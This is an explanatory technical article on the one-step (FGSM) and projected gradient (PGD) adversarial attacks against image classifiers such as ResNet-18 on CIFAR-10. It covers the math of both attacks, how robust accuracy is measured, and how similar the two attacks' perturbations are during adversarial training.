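# One-step and projected gradient attacks: how their perturbations are built, why they resemble each other, and what that means for adversarial training

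## What problem does a gradient attack solve?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change added to an input to make a neural network misclassify it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that altering photographs by amounts too small to see changed how deep networks classified them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their examples, in which AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labels a perturbed photograph of a dog as an ostrich.

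An attacker who knows the network can find such changes with gradients, which measure how the network's error responds to each pixel. The attacker then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many smaller steps and takes correspondingly more computation. Developers also use both attacks for defence. In adversarial training, they perturb the training images and fit the network to the perturbed versions, which makes it considerably harder to fool. This requires a new attack on every image in every pass through the data, so developers could save a lot of computing time if one step gave roughly the same perturbation as many. The evidence on whether it does comes mostly from image classifiers, tested on fairly small images.

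### A classifier and its two gradients

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network is very often ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with shortcut connections that carry signals past blocks of layers. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) uses this dataset and network, with 49,000 of the training images for training and the other 1,000 for monitoring the run.

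For each input the network produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the output is, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. It turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

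$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4 and the other nine classes each have a logit of 0. Then $p_y$ is about 0.86 and the loss is about 0.15. If a small change to the image raises one incorrect class's logit to 5, $p_y$ drops to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35, and the prediction becomes wrong.

Training and attacking both differentiate this loss, but with respect to different things. During training the image stays fixed, and the derivative with respect to the weights (ResNet-18 has about 11 million) shows how to change the network so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. On a CIFAR-10 image it consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one coordinate rose. Croce and Hein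 (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

The factor $p_y - 1$ is negative, so a small step along this gradient tends to lower the correct logit and raise the rival logits, with the most weight on the rivals that already have the highest probability. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output backwards, finds the input gradient using one forward and one backward pass through the network. When $p_y$ is close to 1, however, every factor in the formula is close to 0, and ordinary computer arithmetic can round the whole gradient to zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, even if a damaging perturbation exists nearby.

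Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the network's architecture and weights. Full knowledge of the model is called white-box access. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may have only the model's answers to queries. White-box access is often a generous assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial system, but developers have it when they train or test their own networks.

### How large a change counts as small

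Without a limit on the change, the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a picture of an ostrich. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of a perturbation δ, and the ε-ball is the set of all perturbations within that limit. Which perturbations the ε-ball contains depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

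The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, as long as the result is still a valid image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standardised comparison of defences, uses this budget and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, whose images are much larger, it uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

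These two CIFAR-10 budgets define quite different sets. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. At its corners, where every coordinate has moved by the full 8/255, a perturbation has a Euclidean length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget would move each coordinate by only about 2.3/255. An attacker could also use all of it to move one colour value of one pixel by half the range, which is far outside the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness figures under the two norms are therefore not comparable. Unless a norm is named, ℓ∞ is meant.

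The ε-ball defines a precise problem, but a radius of 8/255 has no deep justification. Researchers settled on budgets small enough that a person should still recognise a perturbed image of a frog as a frog. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness, because it does not cover rotated images or shifted colours.

### A maximum inside a minimum

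Write $L(x+\delta, y)$ for the loss on the perturbed image, with the weights held fixed. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

The attacker wants a misclassification and uses a high loss as a stand-in, because the loss changes gradually and has a gradient to follow. Whether the prediction is correct changes only at the boundary between classes, so it has no useful slope elsewhere. The substitution is reasonable but inexact. With ten classes, a loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong prediction, because the correct class has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have more. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct prediction. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

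Adversarial training wraps a second optimisation around the first. The formulation that nearly everyone now uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With $\theta$ for the weights and the average running over images $x$ with labels $y$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right].$$

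The attack is the inner maximisation, which finds the worst perturbation of each image for the current weights. Training is the outer minimisation, which chooses weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940. The formulation is appealing because a solution protects against every perturbation in the ε-ball, however it was found. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network.

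In practice, an attack returns some perturbation $\hat\delta$ from the ball, and the loss at $\hat\delta$ is at most the true maximum. Training on $\hat\delta$ therefore minimises a lower bound on the maximum loss. This does little harm if the bound is close, but if it is loose, the training loss can fall while the true maximum stays high, which is what happens when one-step training fails.

For the outer problem, the usual recipe is to run the attack, treat the perturbed image as ordinary training data, and take the weight gradient there. It is not obvious that this lowers the maximum loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the weight gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a direction that reduces the maximum. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because common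 network layers have kinks where no derivative exists and the attack finds only approximate maximisers. They support the recipe with experiments in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

### Why the attack is approximate, and what it costs

The true inner maximum is hard to find because a deep network's loss is a highly non-concave function of the pixels. It has many separate peaks inside the ball, and climbing from different starting points can lead to different peaks. Exhaustive search is infeasible, since the cube has $2^{3072}$ corners (a number with 925 digits) and the maximum need not lie at a corner. An efficient exact method is also unlikely. Croce and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly within such balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method avoids running times that explode with the size of the problem.

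Gradient attacks do better than this suggests. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball around each of several test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball but had very similar loss values. So a single run probably reaches a loss close to what any other gradient-based search would reach. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it could still miss an isolated, much higher maximum.

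Even a good enough approximation has to be recomputed throughout training. The best perturbation depends on the image, its label and the current weights, and the weights change after every batch. A perturbation saved from the previous epoch (one full pass through the training images) was computed for a slightly different network.

This repetition makes adversarial training slow. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per image per epoch, for the weights. An attack with k steps adds k more, for the input. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so each image needed eight gradient computations per epoch, compared with one in ordinary training and two in one-step training. On Pan's schedule of 100 epochs over 49,000 images, that would come to about 39 million gradient computations with the seven-step attack and just under 10 million with the one-step attack.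 The difference in running time is smaller. Pan gives about 2 hours for a run of PGD training with ResNet-18 and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest methods that use two passes per step. Two hours is manageable, but the same multiple matters much more when training a large network on millions of large photographs.

Some of the computation can be avoided. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that the backward pass for the weights already performs nearly all the computation needed for an input gradient at the same point, so extending it by one layer, to the pixels, gives both gradients. Earlier methods used a similar trick to speed up adversarial training. No trick removes the basic trade-off that more steps bring the attack closer to the inner maximum but each step requires a gradient.

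### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ε-ball. Computing this exactly is intractable, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where the first one failed. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and perturbation budget used to measure it.

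A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. On the same images, at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Mądry and colleagues also cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all the images the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then be 70% accurate.

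To make their results comparable, most papers now report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a different loss. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8.

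A network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% against the version with the other loss. For a network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under all four attacks together. Croce and Hein traced this gap to the network's logits, which were so large that the input gradient rounded to zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change any prediction, but it made ordinary PGD far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to the adversarial examples that exist.

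AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, though usually a tight one. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under it, less than two points below their own twenty-step result. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of Croce and colleagues' work, has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained by other means. In that column, one entry, MeanSparse, falls from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to that defence.

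A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top entry in April 2026 scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, using a far larger network than ResNet-18 and 300 million additional synthetic training images. For ResNet-18 without the extra images, Pan lists 44.33% under AutoAttack with plain PGD training, and 50.49% when the final network uses a running average of the weights.

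## How do the one-step and the iterated attack build a perturbation?

FGSM can manage with a single gradient because it swaps the loss for a simpler function, one whose maximum over the ε-ball has a formula. Close to the unperturbed image, a smooth loss behaves almost like a linear function of the perturbation. With $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ for the input gradient at that image,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g^\top \delta = L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

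The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget each $\delta_i$ may take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. A CIFAR-10 image therefore gives 3,072 separate problems, and each of them is trivial. If $g_i$ is positive, the term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon$, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Put together, these choices are FGSM:

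$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

FGSM raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Cevher (2023), in *Lecture 11* of an EPFL course, uses dual norms to prove the same result for a linear model. The ℓ1 norm of $g$ is, by definition, the largest value that $g^\top\delta$ can take when no coordinate of δ exceeds 1 in size. No perturbation in the ball therefore raises the linearised loss more than FGSM does, and FGSM falls short of the true maximum only when the real loss is not linear.

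An ℓ2 budget changes the answer, because the coordinates now share one allowance and moving one of them leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and so at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Only a perturbation of full length that points along the gradient reaches this bound, which gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

For two coordinates with a gradient of (1, 0.2) and ε = 1, the ℓ∞ solution is (1, 1) and the ℓ2 solution is about (0.98, 0.20). The ℓ∞ constraint limits each coordinate separately, so a coordinate with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

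### The linearity argument

FGSM came out of a theory about why adversarial examples exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. The usual guess had been that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear. Szegedy and colleagues had found their earlier perturbations with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run throughout training.

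They begin with the precision of the data. Image files discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Now take a linear unit with weights $w$, and add a perturbation δ to its input. The unit's output changes by $w^\top\delta$. With the choice $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, every coordinate pushes the output the same way, and the change is

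$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The largest change to any single input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to $n$. With weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output moves by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 inputs, it moves by about 47. (This assumes that the weights do not shrink as the inputs multiply, which the formula does not guarantee.)

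Random noise of the same size changes the output far less. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, because the contributions from individual input values mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the signs of the perturbation are random, the typical change in output for a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than with aligned signs.

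Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that a perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should also damage a neural network. They observed that designers build networks to behave in largely linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst case in the ball. The loss always rises as a linear score for the correct class falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM is only approximate for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, but it was still effective.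 With the same ε, on all ten MNIST digits, the network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

These results made the linear explanation popular, but an attack can succeed even if the theory behind it is false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the theory more directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so one can count the regions a straight line crosses. If the strict form of the explanation were true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as falsifying the theory's basic assumption, which seems right for the strict form. But FGSM only requires the loss to be nearly linear along the line.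 That is possible even when the line crosses many regions, as long as the slope changes little at each crossing, and a count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes.

### PGD repeats a smaller step

PGD uses each gradient only for a short distance. It takes a small step, computes a new gradient where it lands, and continues from there:

```
delta = 0                        # or random noise in [-eps, eps]
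repeat k times:
    g = input gradient of the loss at x + delta
    delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
    delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x    # keep a valid image
```

The third line computes the gradient at the current perturbed image, whereas FGSM computes it at the original image. The fourth line is the FGSM formula with step size α in place of ε. Each step therefore solves the linearised problem exactly within a cube of half-width α around the current point. A single step of size ε from a zero perturbation is the same as FGSM.

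The clipping in the fifth line is the projection. After a step, δ may lie outside the ε-ball, and the projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the attacker can find the nearest point one coordinate at a time. At a budget of 8/255, clipping moves a coordinate at 9/255 back to 8/255 and leaves coordinates within the limits unchanged. For an ℓ2 ball, the usual step is $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$, and the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. The last line uses clipping to keep the pixels within their valid range.

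In one formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The plus sign makes each step an ascent on the loss L, although the method is called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, −L, which is the same as ascent on L. The name comes from an existing method in optimisation theory. Cevher tells his students that the name is incorrect and writes "ascent" instead.

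He also separates two methods that papers on attacks often treat as one. Textbook projected ascent adds α times the gradient itself, whereas PGD as practitioners use it adds α times the gradient's sign. FGSM is also a special case of the textbook method. If the perturbation starts at zero and a single step is large enough to push every coordinate outside the ball, clipping sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε according to the sign of its gradient. This requires a very large step. If the smallest gradient coordinate has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255, α must exceed 31.

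Mądry and colleagues prefer sign steps because they make the step size easier to choose. The size of an input gradient varies greatly between images and nearly vanishes when the network is confident, so a multiplier that suits one image may barely change another. A sign step moves each coordinate by α unless its gradient is exactly zero. But PGD's steps then don't shrink near a maximum of the loss, so a coordinate whose best value lies inside the ball jumps back and forth across that value.

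### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the sign step with clipping in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, as a straightforward extension of FGSM. They called it the basic iterative method; its present name came later. It started at the original image and changed each colour value by one level out of 255 per step. For a budget of ε levels it took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the ball without too much computation.

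Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a large image classifier. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of two levels, but increasing the budget to about 32 levels reduced accuracy little further. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation destroyed the image content for human viewers too. The basic iterative method produced more effective adversarial images at budgets below 48 levels. They attributed this to its finer perturbations, which left the image content intact.

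The basic iterative method had a modest advantage over FGSM on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an error rate of 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 levels, which is an accuracy of 31% to 37%. Under the basic iterative method with a budget of eight levels, an ordinarily trained Inception v3 had an accuracy of 26.4%. Changing the attack's goal lowered accuracy much more than adding steps did. When the attack moved the image, step by step, towards the class that the network considered least likely, accuracy at the same budget was 1.8%. The formula for this attack differs only slightly, in that it uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the sign of the gradient so that the loss falls.

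On CIFAR-10, iteration by itself made a large difference. Mądry and colleagues attacked a normally trained wide residual network, which kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM but 4.1% under seven steps of PGD. Their PGD attack took steps twice as long as those used on ImageNet and started from random points, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast with ImageNet comes from the data and how much from the settings.

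The main additions of projected gradient descent (PGD) to the older iterated attack were the random start and the min-max formulation that gave the attack its role in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of training methods that use less compute, describes PGD training as the de facto standard for adversarial training.

### Step size, steps, starts and restarts

In k steps of size α, a coordinate can move at most kα, so the attacker has to choose k and α with the size of the ball in mind. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. From a zero start, a coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge in four steps, which leaves three for corrections. From a random start, seven steps can fall slightly short, because a coordinate that starts at −8/255 and needs to reach +8/255 has to travel 16/255 but can move only 14/255.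 Their strongest CIFAR-10 attack used 20 steps of the same size, and other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further.

A smaller step size α lets the attack track changes in the loss gradient more closely, but it then needs more steps to move the same distance. A large α makes the attack more like FGSM and can also make it overshoot, so the last point may not be the best one it found.

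A random start moves the first gradient step away from the clean image, where the slope may not represent the rest of the ball. It also makes the attack vary between runs, since PGD from a fixed start on a fixed network always ends at the same perturbation. An attacker can therefore run the search from many random starts and count the attack as successful if any run makes the network misclassify the image. During training, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

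Adding noise before a single step can strengthen or weaken the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a version of FGSM that starts with a small random move. On the wide network with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy to 25.1%, compared with 32.7% for plain FGSM. On the PGD-trained version of the same network it was weaker, leaving accuracy at 60.3% compared with 56.1%. A smaller network showed the same reversal. A plausible explanation is that the first gradient is misleading in the ordinary network, so moving away from the starting point helps, while in the PGD-trained network that gradient already points in a useful direction and the noise only uses up part of the allowed perturbation.

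Each step takes one gradient pass, so FGSM needs one pass per image, PGD-k needs k, and PGD-k with r restarts needs kr. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their PGD-trained MNIST network give an idea of how much the extra passes strengthen the attack. They used a budget of 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, with PGD steps of size 0.01.

| Attack | Gradient passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
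| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Two thousand passes lowered accuracy by 6.3 points more than one pass did, and the first hundred account for well over half of that difference. However, this network was trained against PGD, so we can't infer much about less robust networks from these figures.

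The steps of one run also have to be computed in sequence, since each gradient depends on where the previous step ended. Restarts are independent, so an attacker with enough hardware can run them in parallel. The experiments in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which brought PGD training to ImageNet, ran on 53 workers, each with a P100 graphics card.

### Corners and interior points

An FGSM perturbation sits at a corner of the cube, with every coordinate at +ε or −ε, apart from two small exceptions. A coordinate with a gradient of exactly zero does not move, and a colour value near the end of its range cannot move the full distance (a value of 250 can rise by only 5 before it reaches 255).

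PGD can also end at a corner if each coordinate's gradient keeps its sign for long enough. Otherwise some coordinates finish inside the ball, either because their gradients change sign along the way or because the steps run out before they reach the edge. With a zero start, steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a coordinate can end at any of nine values, from −8/255 to 8/255 in increments of 2/255, unless the pixel range interferes. With a random start, it can also end anywhere between those values. Each coordinate that finishes inside the ball makes PGD's perturbation shorter in Euclidean length than FGSM's, although both satisfy the same ℓ∞ budget.

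A loss with only two coordinates is enough to show the attacks agreeing and then parting. Let

$$L(\delta) = \delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 - h\,\delta_1\delta_2,$$

with ε = 1, α = 0.5 and a zero start. The number $h$ controls how strongly the coordinates interact, and with it how far the loss departs from a linear function. The gradient is

$$\nabla L = (1 - h\delta_2,\;\; 0.2 - h\delta_1),$$

so moving the first coordinate alters the slope of the second. At zero the gradient is (1, 0.2) for every $h$. FGSM therefore always chooses (1, 1), and the linear approximation always predicts a loss of 1.2 there.

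With $h = 0.1$ the prediction is nearly right. PGD first moves to (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is (0.95, 0.15). Both components are still positive, so the second step reaches (1, 1). The gradient there is (0.9, 0.1), so any further step would leave the square and be projected back to (1, 1). Both attacks return (1, 1), where the loss is 1.1, the highest in the square.

With $h = 0.5$ the first PGD step is the same, but the slope of the second coordinate has already changed sign when the attack computes its next gradient:

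| PGD step | δ | Gradient at δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, −0.05) | 0.475 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.3) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | (1.25, −0.3) | 1.15 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.3) | 1.3 |

PGD ends at (1, −1), where the loss is 1.3, again the highest in the square. FGSM ends at (1, 1), where the loss is only 0.7. Leaving the second coordinate unchanged would have given a higher loss, since the loss at (1, 0) is 1.0. The two perturbations have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so they are orthogonal even though both attacks started from the same gradient. They differ in the second coordinate, where the initial slope was gentle enough for a small amount of curvature to reverse it.

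PGD's result also depends on the number of steps. With $h = 0.3$, PGD reaches (1, 1), where FGSM ends, after two steps and then changes direction. It needs six steps to reach (1, −1), where the loss is 1.1, compared with 0.9 at (1, 1). Someone who compared FGSM with two-step PGD on this loss would conclude that the attacks produce the same perturbation.

Restarts also become useful when the interaction is stronger. With $h = 2$, the loss has two local maxima on the square, 2.8 at (1, −1) and 1.2 at (−1, 1). PGD reaches the higher one when it starts from zero. If it starts from (−0.5, 0.8), the gradient is (−0.6, 1.2), and the first step moves it to (−1, 1), where it stays for all remaining steps.

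## How similar are the perturbations, and by what measure?

In the two-coordinate example, FGSM and PGD started from the same gradient but could still produce perpendicular perturbations. On real images, which have thousands of coordinates, some researchers compare the perturbations directly, by the angle between them or the share of coordinates that move in the same direction. Others compare the effect on the network, by the loss each attack reaches or the outputs it produces. These measures can disagree, and some findings that seem to conflict come from different measures or comparisons.

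### Cosine and the share of equal signs

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations,

$$\cos(\delta_F, \delta_P) = \frac{\delta_F^\top \delta_P}{\|\delta_F\|_2\,\|\delta_P\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two perturbations depends on their directions and not their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

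For two perturbations at corners of the ε-ball, the cosine has a simple meaning. Every coordinate is then +ε or −ε. Let $d$ be the number of coordinates and $q$ the share of them in which the signs differ. Each coordinate with equal signs adds ε² to the dot product, and each coordinate with different signs subtracts ε². Both perturbations have length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\cos = \frac{(1-q)\,d\varepsilon^2 - q\,d\varepsilon^2}{d\varepsilon^2} = 1 - 2q.$$

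A cosine of 0.82 means that 9% of the signs differ, or about 276 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of the signs differ, and at 0, half do, as expected if the signs were random.

For two random corners, the cosine is the average of 3,072 independent values of +1 or −1. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so nearly all random pairs have cosines between −0.054 and 0.054. Even a cosine of 0.2 is far more than chance would produce. (Real perturbations contain patterns that extend over neighbouring pixels, so two unrelated ones could stray somewhat further from zero than independent signs do.)

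The formula is only approximate when PGD leaves coordinates inside the ball. If PGD agrees with FGSM on every sign, but the sizes of its coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and ε, the cosine is about 0.87. The formula would then give 7% of signs as different, although none are.

### Loss and outputs

The cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, even though some coordinates affect the loss more than others. If the loss were linear, flipping the signs of a set $D$ of FGSM's coordinates would reduce the total gain of $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$ by $2\varepsilon\sum_{i \in D}|g_i|$. Flipping 9% of the signs removes 18% of the gain if those coordinates have gradients of average size, and almost none of it if their gradients are close to zero.

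In practice the attacks disagree mostly where the gradient is small. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared the signs of FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations, both without a random start. One epoch before the network lost its robustness, 17.58% of the signs differed. After they zeroed the 40% of FGSM's coordinates with the smallest gradients and excluded them from the count, the signs that still differed made up 6.49% of all coordinates. So the attacks disagreed on about 28% of the coordinates with small gradients and about 11% of the others.

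The ratio of the losses reached takes these weights into account. It is also more relevant to adversarial training, because the lower bound that training minimises is the same whichever corner the attack finds, provided the loss there is equally high. The two measures can differ widely. In the two-coordinate example with $h = 0.3$, the cosine between the two perturbations is 0, yet FGSM reaches 82% of PGD's loss.

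Comparing the network's outputs shows differences that can't be seen from the loss alone. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so two perturbations of a frog image can give exactly the same loss even if one makes the network predict "deer" and the other "cat". The distance between the two sets of logits would be large.

### Networks after adversarial training

When a network is still robust to both attacks, a one-step attack is nearly as effective as a multi-step one. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and measured both attacks on the test images during training. Until robustness collapsed around epoch 23, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Just before the collapse, accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and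 40.1% under PGD.

The 5% figure slightly understates the difference between the attacks, because both losses include the network's loss on the clean image. If the clean loss were 1.0 and FGSM raised it to 1.6, a PGD loss of 1.68 would be 5% higher in total, but PGD would have increased the loss by 13% more. The average could also hide a minority of images on which the single step fails badly, but the accuracy gap of 3.4 points suggests that this minority was small.

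The perturbations are also similar. In a preprint, Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and measured a cosine similarity of 0.82 between that attack's perturbations and those of ten-step PGD. This was at the last checkpoint before robustness collapsed, when the network still had 44% accuracy under PGD. When the network used a running average of its weights, the similarity stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

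*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) makes the widest comparison, covering 25 CIFAR-10 networks. It is also a single-author preprint, and drafting notes remain in the text. Its accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used about 200 images. Gomes ran PGD for ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, and averaged the cosine similarity between the PGD and FGSM perturbations over the images. The figures below are for attacks at 8/255. The shares of differing signs are calculated from the cosines using the formula for corners, except that Golgooni and colleagues counted the differing signs, so their cosine is calculated from that count.

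| Training | Measured by | FGSM–PGD cosine | Signs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | Pan | 0.82 | about 9% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | Gomes | 0.70 | about 15% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | Golgooni and colleagues | about 0.65 | 17.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | Gomes | 0.72 | about 14% |
| PGD, 16/255 | Gomes | 0.79 | about 10% |
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | Gomes | 0.29 | about 35% |
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | Gomes | 0.06 | about 47% |

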